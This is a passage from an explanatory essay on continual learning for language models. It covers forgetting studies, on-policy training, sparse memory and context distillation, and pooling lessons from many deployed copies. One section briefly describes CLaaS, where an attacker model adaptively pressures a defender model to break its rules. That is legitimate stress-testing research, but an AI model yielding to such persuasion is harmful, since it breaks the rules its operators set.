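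The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*. They took four sizes of the BLOOMZ model and trained each on five writing tasks in sequence, such as simplifying a text and composing a headline, without replay. Larger models forgot more. These are the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects:

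| Model | Score before | Score after | Average relative loss during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ 1.1B | 27.2% | 23.8% | 9.5% |
| BLOOMZ 1.7B | 28.7% | 24.5% | 10.7% |
| BLOOMZ 3B | 30.0% | 24.3% | 14.6% |
| BLOOMZ 7.1B | 33.1% | 25.6% | 18.4% |

The last column rises with size because only the largest model started well above 25%, the score expected from guessing on MMLU's four-answer questions. Every model ended up near 25%, so the largest lost the most. Luo and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves. On their reading test, which also has four answers per question, the models started further above 25%. The smallest lost about 80% of that margin and the largest about 66%, which fits Lampinen's view better than theirs.

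Apart from its size, a model's earlier training also affects how much it forgets. Luo and colleagues compared LLaMA 7B with Alpaca, which is the same model after further training on 52,000 varied instructions. Over the five tasks, LLaMA's average score on reasoning tests fell from 58.7% to 40.4%, while Alpaca's fell only from 60.1% to 53.7%. BLOOM and BLOOMZ, a similar pair, showed the opposite pattern, so varied training doesn't always protect a model. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that forgetting also became severe as the amount of fine-tuning data grew, although a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights forgot much less than one with half a billion.

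The studies disagree partly because they measure forgetting differently and partly because they train differently. Luo and colleagues trained rather weak models on one narrow task after another and did nothing to protect old abilities. A developer mixes its data, tests each checkpoint and discards the runs that go wrong. Lampinen's argument from working products therefore shows that careful training can keep forgetting under control, but not that careless training is safe, even for a large model. This is fairly good news for pooling, since the developer would do the training and has its old data for replay.

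### Why on-policy training forgets less

The choice of training method also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce answers that someone else wrote, with reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, which rewarded only success. They trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a robot model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. Before and after training, they tested the language models on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, including MMLU and a programming test.

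A model may keep its old abilities only because a training method taught it little. To account for this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. As models improved at the new task, their scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning. In mathematics, even a small gain on the new task from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in the old scores.

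Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict the amount of forgetting under either method. The best was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is a question from the new task $\tau$, and $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ and $\pi(y \mid x)$ are the probabilities of answer $y$ before and after training. This is a KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is 0 if nothing has changed and large if the new model rarely gives the answers that the old one favored. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small test network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even, and 71% in the language models. In the small network, the size of the changes to the weights was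 a much worse predictor. It accounted for 58% of the variation even when Shenfeld and colleagues gave more importance to the weights that elastic weight consolidation would protect.

Reinforcement learning changes the answers less because it starts from what the model already does. Suppose a model enters the contractor's bill in three ways. It books the full amount 60% of the time, which is wrong, splits off the retention in the usual layout 30% of the time, and splits it off in an unusual layout 10% of the time. If training keeps only the correct answers and leaves their proportions alone, the model will use the usual layout 75% of the time and the unusual one 25%. No other mix of correct answers is closer to the model's original behavior. A person writing training examples might use the unusual layout every time, which would make the model just as accurate but change its answers much more.

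Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning can also penalize wrong answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two differences separately on the chemistry task. Training only on the model's own correct answers, with no penalties, caused as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. When a method penalized wrong answers but used other people's examples, the model forgot about as much as with supervised fine-tuning. The benefit therefore comes from training on-policy, meaning on the current model's own outputs. In the small network, supervised training did even better than reinforcement learning when its examples were chosen to keep the divergence as low as possible. The largest language model in these tests had only 3 billion weights, and Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why moving further on a new task should damage old abilities.

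This is encouraging for Cursor's cycle. But on-policy learning causes little forgetting partly because it strengthens answers that the model already gives some of the time. For the same reason, it would struggle to teach the 5% rule. On-policy context distillation tries to solve this by supplying the missing fact in the context during training. Otherwise, the fact has to come from outside text, and training on outside text makes models forget.

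### Giving new facts their own weights

When two lessons interfere because they share weights, one remedy is to store them in different weights. In the two-weight model, we can add a third weight that only B uses, so that A's input is (1, 1, 0) and B's is (1, 0, 1). If we freeze the first two weights at 0.5 and train the third from 0, it rises to 0.5. B's output becomes 1, and A's doesn't change.

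Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, do this on a larger scale. They replace one layer in the middle of a 1.3-billion-weight language model with a memory of a million slots, of which the model uses only a few dozen to about a hundred for each token. The difficulty is to find the slots that belong to a new fact, because many of the slots it uses also serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues borrow a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document. The score of slot $i$ is

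$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log \frac{|B| + 1}{n_i + 1}$$

where $c(i)$ counts how often the new text uses the slot, $|B|$ is the number of batches of ordinary text set aside for comparison (1,000 here), and $n_i$ is how many of those batches also use it. A slot that all 1,000 batches use gets a score of 0, since the logarithm of 1 is 0, and it stays frozen. For a slot that only nine of them use, the logarithm is about 4.6. Training then changes only the slots with the highest scores.

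In the main test, the model learned 1,000 facts from a trivia quiz one at a time, with each training step using rewordings of a single fact. Lin and colleagues measured forgetting on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. The model's score there fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights and by 71% with LoRA, a common type of adapter. With sparse memory fine-tuning, which could change only 500 slots at each step, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned at least as many of the new facts. In a second test, the model read 1,824 Wikipedia passages one after another. All three methods could reach the same accuracy on questions about the passages, but the model again forgot much less with the sparse method.

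This is the closest method here to what the bookkeeper needs, because the model learns a fact from a few rewordings and keeps most of what it knew. The test was small, though. If every fact needed 500 slots to itself, the million slots would be used up after 2,000 facts, so lessons from thousands of firms would have to share slots and could interfere again. The method also requires a model with a memory layer, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes adding such layers to models that are already trained. This again caused very little forgetting, while ordinary fine-tuning badly damaged the models' mathematical ability. Both papers mainly test whether models learn facts, whereas a habit like checking a builder's contract before booking an invoice may depend on weights throughout the network.

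### Sudden and gradual damage

In a full-sized network, one lesson can interfere with another in more than one way. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, September 2026) starts from a general form of the dot product in the two-weight model. A training step on one token changes the model's confidence in another by roughly the step size times the dot product of the two gradients. When the dot product is negative, learning the first token makes the second less likely. The paper distinguishes "collision", where a few strong updates do most of the harm, from "erosion", where many weak ones add up.

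Collisions happen when the model is confident and the training text contradicts it. Ren and colleagues measure the strength of such a conflict with a quantity they call token energy:

$$E = 1 - 2p + \sum_j p_j^2$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token in the training text and $p_j$ is the probability of each token in the vocabulary. If the model was torn evenly between the right token and another, $E$ is 0.5. If it was 95% sure of a wrong token and gave the right one 1%, $E$ is about 1.88, close to the maximum of 2. Text that other people wrote contains many such tokens, and a model's own outputs contain few. Ren and colleagues offer this as the reason why on-policy training forgets less, which would partly fill the gap that Shenfeld and colleagues left.

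They then fine-tuned small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and skipped every token with an energy above 1.8 or 1.5. The models kept more of their general abilities, and their mathematics scores changed by at most 2.6 points. Skipping every token above 1.0 removed so many ordinary tokens that the models learned much less.

This works for mathematics because a model can learn the method from thousands of other tokens, but a correction at work is different. If a copy is 95% sure that an entry should begin with 20 and the bookkeeper writes 19, that token has an energy of about 1.88, and the filter would discard it. The most important corrections are often those where the model was confidently wrong, so a filter that prevents collisions could also remove them.

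The filter did almost nothing against erosion. The same mathematics training teaches a model to begin its answers with phrases such as "To solve this". On a multiple-choice question, where the model should answer A, B, C or D, each training example makes the letters only slightly less likely, but every example pushes in the same direction. A benchmark that compares only the four letters with each other can miss this, because the best letter can remain the most likely of the four while all of them become unlikely. Giving the new training a different answer format from the one users rely on did help. The model still learned the mathematics, and most of the damage affected the training format. For a developer that trains on office sessions, erosion may be the harder problem to notice, since no single session would stand out as the cause.

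Ren and colleagues also found loss of plasticity, much earlier in training than Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did. They trained a model on about 100 million tokens of medical text, very little compared with pretraining, and it became steadily slower to learn mathematics, programming and general question answering, but no slower to learn more medicine. Part of the cause was the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into scores for each token. Error signals reach the rest of the network through that layer during training, and it had become worse at passing on signals from other subjects. Putting back the original last layer restored part of the ability to learn. The two studies measured plasticity differently, but together they suggest that it declines faster with narrow data than with varied data, so a model that learned from one trade would be at greater risk than one that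 learned from all of them.

### Old memories in a changed model

Beren Millidge argues in *Continual Learning Explains Interesting Phenomena Human Memory* (2025) that new training can make stored memories unreadable even if it does no direct damage. A memory system that stores experience in the brain's internal code depends on that code staying the same. Continual learning keeps changing the code, so old memories become harder to keep usable as the system learns more. The system could rewrite all of them after every change, but the work would grow with the number of memories, and a long-term store is useful mainly because it doesn't need constant updating.

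Millidge's examples come from human memory. He suggests that adults can't recall early childhood because the way the brain encodes information changed so much afterward, and that a rusty skill comes back quickly because a little practice updates the old pattern. He calls this "mostly speculation", and the examples also fit other explanations. There is better support for the underlying point, that stored memories stop matching a network as it changes, in AI systems, where an engineer can see this happen to a stored KV cache when the weights change. Lin and colleagues' memory slots would have the same problem if the rest of the network kept learning, because the way it looks up slots would change. They avoid this by freezing everything except the slots, but then the rest of the model can't improve.

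One solution Millidge considers is a fixed interface between parts that change. His example is language. Two people can talk even though their brains differ and keep changing, because the words stay nearly the same. Written notes give a language model such an interface. If a developer released new weights every five hours, it would have to rebuild anything stored in the model's internal code with each release, but every version could still read the line "Contractor X: 5% retention on every invoice".

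## Whether a session's lessons can be moved into the weights

If the contractor's 5% rule were in the weights, no copy would have to find and read a note about it. To put it there, the developer would first have to turn the session with the bookkeeper into training data, and the transcript, the obvious choice, works badly.

### What a transcript teaches

Ordinary fine-tuning on a transcript makes each token more likely after the tokens that came before it. In the bookkeeper's session, the invoice comes first, then the copy's wrong entry of $20,000, then the correction, then the right entry of $19,000. Training on this teaches the model to book $20,000 when it sees the invoice and $19,000 after someone objects. The next morning's copy sees an invoice and no objection, so it is even more likely than before to book $20,000. The developer can leave the copy's mistakes out of the loss, but training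 on the rest mostly teaches the model to accept corrections, which it could already do. Part of the update also goes toward learning the customer's address and the bookkeeper's phrasing.

In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model learns from being fine-tuned on the history of its own attempts at a task. They first let a model attempt each of 749 programming tasks several times with the history of its earlier attempts in context. The model solved 76.4% of the tasks with that history and 5.3% without it. They then fine-tuned the model on the histories and tested it without them. It solved 8.0%, an improvement only 3.8% as large as the one from having the history in context. On six text adventure games, the same training made the model slightly worse.

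Reinforcement learning doesn't copy the mistakes, but it gets very little information from a long session. If a session succeeds with probability $p$, a verdict of success or failure carries

$$-p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is one bit when the odds are even and about half a bit when the model succeeds 90% of the time. Spread over a session of 10,000 tokens, one bit comes to a ten-thousandth of a bit per token, and the verdict doesn't identify the token that mattered. The training can find it only by comparing many attempts. On the programming tasks, reinforcement learning used 9.6 times as many attempts as Gou and colleagues' own method, described below, and still reached only 17.7%.

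### Context distillation, token by token

Context distillation gets a signal at every token by comparing a model with itself. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, describe the version that has attracted most of the recent interest. In its basic form it works like this:

1. The developer makes two instances of one model. The teacher has the lesson in its context, and its weights stay frozen. The student doesn't have the lesson, and its weights can change.
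2. The student gets a task, such as an invoice, and writes an answer.
3. The teacher writes nothing. It reads the student's answer and computes, at each token, the probabilities that it would have given to the possible next tokens.
4. The training software measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, averages this over the answer, and changes the student's weights to reduce it.
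5. The student gets another task, and the process repeats.

At position $t$ in the student's answer, let $q_t(v)$ be the probability that the student gives to token $v$, and $p_t(v)$ the probability that the teacher gives it with the lesson in context. The divergence at that position is

$$d_t = \sum_v q_t(v) \ln\frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

For an answer of $n$ tokens, the loss is the average

$$\frac{d_1 + d_2 + \cdots + d_n}{n}$$

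and training lowers it over many tasks and answers. The quantity $d_t$ is called the reverse KL divergence because the student's probabilities do the weighting. The older form of context distillation uses the forward divergence, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, and trains on answers that the teacher wrote.

Suppose the student has reached the amount due in 30 days and is torn between a token for 19 and one for 20, with a probability of 0.5 for each. The teacher has read the bookkeeper's rule and gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is

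$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 \text{ nats}$$

(A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The lesson doesn't affect predictions of the customer's name or the date, so the student's and teacher's predictions match there and the divergence is close to 0. The update therefore comes almost entirely from the token the lesson is about.

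This partly solves the problem that on-policy training only strengthens answers the model already gives. The student doesn't have to write 19 to learn it, because the teacher's probabilities cover the tokens that the student didn't choose. But the lesson is harder to learn when the student is confidently wrong. With two possible tokens, the pull on the student's internal score for the right one is

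$$q(1-q)\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

where $q$ and $p$ are now the student's and teacher's probabilities for the right token. With the teacher at 0.9, the pull is 0.55 if the student gives 19 an even chance, 0.24 at 5% and 0.009 at a tenth of a percent. With the forward divergence, the pull is simply $p - q$, so it is strongest where the student is most wrong. Ye and colleagues also save computing by including only the student's most likely tokens, so a right answer far down the student's list gets no direct pull at all.

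In their tests, on-policy context distillation nearly always beat the older version. On a medical exam, for example, a Llama model with 3 billion weights scored 59.4% without instructions and 66.4% with a page of instructions optimized by another system for such questions. Without the instructions, it scored 71.0% after the older distillation and 76.3% after the on-policy version. The student, which is trained to work without the instructions, can outdo the teacher, which has them, because the student practices on many tasks and combines what it learns from the teacher on each.

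On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel favored this method because nobody has to score the session. It only needs a model that learns the right thing from its context. That requirement is also its main limit, because a student model can't learn much from a teacher model that learned the wrong thing from its context, and today's models overlook things in theirs.

### A cycle of playing and training

A month later, in March 2026, largely the same team at Microsoft Research built a full deployment cycle around the method in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026). They used two small text puzzles. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a three-by-three grid with two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target on a six-by-six grid. Nobody told the models the rules, and they had to work them out from replies such as a report that a move had hit a wall.

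Each round has three stages. In the first, extraction, the model plays, then reads 15 to 50 of its games one at a time and adds lessons to a list, without getting scores or right answers. In the second, consolidation, the developer collects more games, cuts them off at each point where the model has to move, and uses these positions as tasks for on-policy context distillation. Only the teacher has one of the lists in context. The developer needs only the recordings for this, not access to the place where users run the model. In the third stage, the updated model plays again, and its better games provide material for the next round.

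These were the pass rates in the first round on maps that the models hadn't trained on:

| Model and game | Experience used | Before | With it in context | After training, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | Raw transcripts | 7.5% | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | Its own lessons | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | Lessons from Qwen3-4B | 7.3% | 18.0% | 22.7% |
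| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | Its own lessons | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |

The raw transcripts again taught almost nothing once they were out of the context. The small model also learned more from its own lessons than from a larger model's, perhaps because the larger model recommended strategies the small one couldn't carry out. Copies of a single model would not have this problem. Mistral did gain more from Sonnet's notes than from its own, but Sonnet's notes mostly stated a bank's rules.

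Pass rates rose again in later rounds on both games, and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights all gained from a second round. By the third round, the 1.7-billion-weight model used about 70% as many tokens per move as at the start. To check for forgetting, Dong and colleagues tested that model on IF-Eval, a set of prompts with instructions that software can check. Its score stayed close to its starting value, while the older, off-policy form of context distillation clearly lowered it.

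Nothing in the cycle checks whether a lesson is true. The sample lessons for Sokoban describe the box as an obstacle and walking to the target as the goal, although the player is supposed to push the box there. The model's pass rate nearly tripled, so its lists of lessons evidently helped, but training also put the errors into the weights. If a copy working in an office guessed wrong about why a bookkeeper had objected, training would put that guess into the weights too.

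Each round of the cycle also used 1,280 or 6,400 game samples to consolidate the lessons (20 or 100 updates with 64 games each). A lesson that comes up only once might still be consolidated this way, because the lessons came from at most 50 games and the rest only supplied positions in which to practice them. One message from the bookkeeper could likewise supply the rule, and the developer would then need a large number of invoices to practice on, including many from bakeries and other businesses where the rule doesn't apply. The experiment didn't test this, because every game had the same rules and gave the model another chance to discover them.

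### Learning from a session that nobody can repeat

Gou and colleagues didn't need a second batch of experience. Their teacher reads a condensed record of a whole session. The developer then goes back through the session and has the teacher choose what to do at each step. The student trains on those choices without seeing the record. Whatever the teacher chooses, the developer moves on to the next recorded step, so nobody has to work out what the choice would have led to.

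This corrects the fault in the transcript. The copy booked $20,000, but a teacher that has read the bookkeeper's later objection would book $19,000 at that point, and the student learns to do the same when it sees the invoice. With this method, the model solved 51.4% of the programming tasks without any history in context, keeping 64.8% of the gain. On the adventure games, it kept 93.4% of the gain.

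These results come from tasks the model had already attempted, and the programming records included whatever repair finally worked. The results show that the weights can hold what happened in a session of hundreds of steps. They are weaker evidence that the model would do better on a new task of the same kind.

### Many rounds in a row

A model that learned on the job would have to move lessons into its weights every night, and a method that works once may not keep working. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*, trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights to answer questions by searching the web. On-policy context distillation gave strong gains in the first round, but the gains disappeared over further rounds, and in some versions the model ended up worse than it was before the first round.

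One cause was that some lessons were too specific. Of the lessons about particular cases, 93.9% contained names or other strings from one question, and 74.4% contained a web address or domain. These specific lessons helped at first and then did harm, while general principles lasted longer. This suggests that the general point that builders' customers often hold back money is more likely to last than the contractor's 5%, which is the kind of detail that did not.

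Another cause was giving the teacher the whole list of lessons at every step. After three rounds, models trained this way answered too early 63.8% of the time, often without searching at all. When a selector gave the teacher only the lessons relevant to the current step, the models never answered too early. The models trained with the full list also became worse at using lessons in their context. Since each round's model is the next round's teacher, the teaching got worse too.

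Chen and colleagues found that the off-policy form, in which the student trains on complete answers by the teacher, was more stable over several rounds. Once a student makes a mistake, an on-policy teacher can only comment on the steps that follow from it, which the teacher would never have taken. Patel mentions a possible fix in which the teacher rewrites the answer from the mistake onward. The finding is compatible with the evidence that on-policy training forgets less, because that evidence concerns unrelated abilities, whereas in these tests on-policy training was worse at continuing to improve new ones. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) similarly concludes that a related method, SDPO, is good for specializing a model but fragile for continual learning.

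The collapse may be avoidable. *ReSAIL* (2026) adds training that preserves the model's ability to use lessons in its context. It reports gains that lasted through three deployment cycles in two text-based environments, including with Microsoft's method. A model updated nightly would complete three cycles in only three nights.

### A hundred scenarios, each met once

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a model can learn from one-off events. It gave a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights a single attempt at each of 100 scenarios. In each one, the model had to follow a set of complicated rules while a second model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved. Before any training, the attacks cut the defender's success rate from 54.3% to 27.2%.

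CLaaS stands for "continual learning as a service". One chip runs the model for users, and another trains an adapter on their sessions and loads the new version while the model is in use. The system stores sessions in a replay buffer and trains on each one repeatedly to get more out of it. Fallah and colleagues compared several ways of learning. The best was SDPO, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has written feedback on the attempt in its context. It finished with a success rate of 75.2%, against 49.0% for the best method that learned from scores alone. A version that kept examples in context and left the weights unchanged reached 24.1%. SDPO also lost less of what it had learned on earlier scenarios, 4.2 points against 8.9.

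The comparison with context is weak, because the version that used context did worse than the model with no learning at all. A better system of notes might have helped much more. Also, each scenario came up only once, but all 100 taught much the same lesson, to keep to the rules under pressure. After only 20 scenarios, the model already did far better on the ones it hadn't seen. The contractor's rule has no similar examples to help the model learn it.

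Developers also can't make up for scarce experience just by training on old sessions for longer. With one of the score-based methods, results improved as sessions stayed in the buffer for up to 25 updates, but at 50 the training became unstable because the model had changed too much since producing them. SDPO remained stable at 50.

### Training against summarizing

Programming agents often summarize their context when it fills up, then summarize the summary when it fills up again. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, compared this with nightly training. They generated ten long conversations about software projects and wrote 1,146 questions about them. In the summarizing condition, a model cut the conversation to a sixth of its length, worked through about 60,000 tokens of new material, and repeated both steps twice. In the training condition, another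 model extracted facts from all the conversations and wrote 20 short exchanges about each fact. The researchers used these exchanges to train an adapter for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, which then answered the questions with nothing else in its context.

| What the questions asked about | Nothing in context | After three summaries | After training | Full conversation in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
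| The user's preferences | 31.8% | 62.0% | 94.3% | 91.1% |
| Mistakes and their corrections | 9.1% | 36.3% | 74.6% | 93.0% |
| Facts about the project | 7.7% | 31.5% | 78.2% | 89.3% |
| All questions | 11.8% | 36.8% | 80.4% | 90.1% |

The model needed to see each idea in many wordings. Dennis and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which a model trained on one statement of a fact could recite the statement but often couldn't answer a differently worded question about it. Training on many paraphrases solved this. In the Dennis study, each idea appeared in 40 to 60 exchanges, and each of the ten conversations, with its continuations, produced about 18,000 training examples. Training took about an hour and a half on one data-center chip, and the whole process cost around $5 per user per night.

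Training clearly beat repeated summaries, but summaries are a poor form of notes. The extraction step produced about 920 facts per project, many of them duplicates. At 40 tokens each, the full list would be about 37,000 tokens, which would fit easily in a current model's context. Some of the gain therefore came from the extraction, and the study doesn't show that weights hold the facts better than a file would. Each night, a new adapter was also trained on everything so far, which avoids the problem of repeated rounds but takes more compute as the history grows. The study didn't test the model's general abilities afterward.

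### When the user's reaction decides what to learn

In all these experiments, the lessons came from a reliable source or from games that responded to every move. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied what happens over weeks when a model has to decide for itself which of its work was good. Each day, a small model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights did 30 tasks, and each night Kongsilp trained an adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted. He ran this 127 times, for up to a simulated year.

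Most runs used a simulated online shop, where the smaller model started with a score of 13 out of 100, mainly because it seldom finished a purchase. When the true outcome determined what it learned from, it reached 62 within a week and stayed near that score, for the whole year in one run. When the model judged its own work, it reached about 55 in a week and then fell to 27 by day 14. Adding the user's comments to its judgment didn't help. In five runs that used both and lasted a year each, the average score peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5.

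A separate, frozen model that judged sessions only by the user's reactions did better at first, but it counted some failures as successes because the shoppers warmly thanked the assistant for trying, even though they left without the shoes they wanted. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night because the assistant had learned to give up without buying anything. The first night produced so few lessons that a single bad one could make up most of the training.

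Kongsilp then built a judge that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of five runs reached 53 to 60 by day 14, close to the result when the model learned from the true outcome. But by day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at least 90% of their lessons came from real successes. Clear verdicts were rare, so the model got only about 2 lessons a day, compared with 20 when it learned from the true outcome. Kongsilp leaves the cause open, but one possibility is overtraining. The nightly replay held the latest 40 to 50 lessons, so at 2 a day the model may have trained on each one for three weeks instead of two or three nights.

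In a second setting, customer service, the model learned the wrong things even though the judge interpreted customers' reactions correctly. Customers couldn't see the company's database, so they sincerely thanked the agent after it had used the wrong payment method or missed a detail. Only 20% of the conversations the judge accepted had succeeded, and the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. The contractor's customers may likewise not discover a mistake for eight months, whereas the bookkeeper can at least see a wrong entry in the ledger.

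Larger models may judge their own work better, and Kongsilp's users were simulated. The method also trained on accepted attempts and some pairs of better and worse attempts, rather than on lessons drawn from them. But the same method kept working for a year when attempts were judged by the true outcome, so the choice of lessons probably matters more here than the training.

### Where training beats notes

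*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of adapting one model, Qwen3 with 8 billion weights, as its work changes. Two change only text. GEPA rewrites the standing instructions, and ACE keeps a playbook. Four train all the weights, by supervised learning, reinforcement learning or self-distillation. Of the last two, Cartridges compresses material into a trained cache, and In-place TTT temporarily changes a few weights. In most tests, each method got 500 examples per stage, and the four that train all the weights made only about 16 updates on them.

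Training had its clearest advantage when the model moved between unrelated tasks, from using software tools to answering financial questions to biology. GEPA improved quickly on finance but lost almost all of that gain after rewriting its instructions for biology. A form of self-distillation was the only method that finished at or above its starting level on all three. But GEPA had to carry one set of instructions from task to task. A store with separate notes for each kind of work wouldn't have to overwrite the finance notes, so this result is evidence against using a single prompt more than against notes in general.

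Training also beat the text methods on a pattern too faint to write down. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, year by year, and predicted whether each share price would rise in the next 30 days. Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years, while the text methods got worse at predicting them. GEPA, one of the text methods, had written generic advice about reading financial reports. Weights should be better at this task, since no single report states the lesson. The evidence is thin, though, because with 50 test reports a year, chance can easily move a year's score by seven points.

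The results favor training much less for changed facts. Using monthly versions of Wikipedia, the study tested whether models could learn what had changed without altering what they knew about other facts. GEPA learned the most changes, but both it and self-distillation made answers about stable facts worse. Reinforcement learning produced a modest gain without that damage. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* then repeated the test with cleaner questions and finer scoring. The damage from self-distillation disappeared, but supervised learning and one form of self-distillation learned none of the changes. The study lists 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing in each period. If the two sets don't overlap, training could hardly have taught the models the test answers.

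The fourth test used chains of tasks in a copy of Gmail, where each step depended on the one before. On three-step chains, a playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%, and training raised the 8-billion-weight model's from zero to 40.0%. These results can't show whether a playbook or training works better, because the models differed and the smaller one learned from a stronger agent's successes.

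The case for moving lessons into the weights is therefore strongest for skills and faint patterns, and weakest for facts that fit on one line. The study's versions of some methods also differ from those described above. For example, its SDPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers, while the SDPO in CLaaS learns from written feedback.

### One correction and thousands of examples

A new assistant at the accounting firm would need to hear about the 5% only once. The assistant would probably get the next invoice right, and might ask whether the rule also covers the contractor's small repair jobs. In the experiment by Dennis and colleagues, the model was trained on 40 to 60 versions of each idea, eight times over. That is some 320 to 480 exposures per idea, and the model still got about a fifth of the questions wrong.

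However, a model wrote most of those examples, not the user. Sample efficiency can mean how much a system learns from each training example or how much it learns from each event in the world, and self-generated practice improves only the second. Given one message, a model could write a thousand invoices from builders and bakeries, and a teacher with the bookkeeper's rule in context could then show the student how to book them. For a rule like this, the remaining gap between the model and the assistant is mainly the cost of computing, which is not large at $5 a night.

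Practice can't supply what the message left out. If small repairs are exempt and the bookkeeper didn't say so, every generated invoice for a small repair will wrongly hold back 5%, and the student will learn the mistake. The assistant's question would have prevented this. A copy could ask too, but the developer would have to train it to notice, before it starts practicing, what it doesn't know.

To learn skills, the model also has to imagine how the world responds. Patel imagines a "/dream" command that would spend huge amounts of computing on such practice, replacing the command that now summarizes a full context. Gou and colleagues instead limited their imagined continuations to a single decision, because small errors in a simulated world add up over a long session. A model can easily simulate a ledger, but not a client who gets a phone call about an odd invoice, and a copy that practiced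 on invented clients would learn to handle them rather than real ones.

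## Whether lessons from many deployments fit in one shared model

Even if a copy could reliably turn one correction from a bookkeeper into a lasting change in its weights, a developer with 10,000 such copies would still have to decide which of their lessons to add to the weights that every customer uses.

### Four kinds of lesson

A copy that handled invoices for a year would learn some skills that are useful at any firm, such as checking a builder's contract for a retention before booking the bill. It would also learn local facts, such as this contractor's 5% retention, and preferences that differ between firms. For example, one firm puts retentions in a separate account, while another keeps the whole bill in one account and tags the part that isn't due yet. Some of what the copy learned would be confidential, such as whom the contractor bills and how thin its margins are.

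The value of pooling what copies learn depends on how many skills are useful at more than one company. In December 2025, Patel considered the objection that building a skill into a model once is more efficient than teaching it again at every company. He agreed for common tools such as browsers, and he counted sharing knowledge across copies among the key advantages of future AI. But he thought people underestimate how many of the skills in most jobs are specific to one company. That is a good argument for learning on the job, but it weakens the case for pooling, because such skills are of little use to copies at other companies.

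The kinds also overlap. Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, the founders of Engram, which trains a separate model for each team of workers, discussed this in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. Lin doubts that anyone can separate facts from skills, because a model that has to look up basic facts at every step of its reasoning will make little progress. A skill can be confidential too. If an accounting firm has found a quick way to spot padded invoices, that may be what its clients pay for. So to sort lessons, a developer has to know each one's form, who else could use it, and whether its owner would agree to share it.

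### Two firms, opposite corrections

Suppose firm A corrects its copy whenever it leaves a retention in the main account, and firm B corrects its copy whenever it moves one out. Let $p$ be the probability that the shared model uses a separate account, which it computes from an internal score $z$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A training step on A's correction raises the score by $\eta(1-p)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and a step on B's correction lowers it by $\eta p$. If a share $f$ of all the corrections are like A's, the average change is

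$$\eta\left[f(1-p) - (1-f)p\right] = \eta(f-p)$$

Training therefore moves $p$ toward $f$ and stops when the two are equal. With one firm on each side, a model that starts at 50% stays there, because the two corrections cancel. If 90 of 100 firms agree with A, the model ends up at 90%, so nine times out of ten it gives the other ten firms the entry they keep rejecting. More corrections in the same proportions wouldn't help them.

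The two corrections add up instead of canceling if the model can tell the firms apart. Suppose it has an input $x$ that is 1 at firms like A and −1 at firms like B, and its score is $z = wx$, with $w$ starting at 0. A's correction still pushes the score up, which raises $w$. B's correction pushes the score down, but since $x$ is negative there, that also raises $w$. By the time $w$ reaches 3, the model uses a separate account 95% of the time at A and 5% of the time at B.

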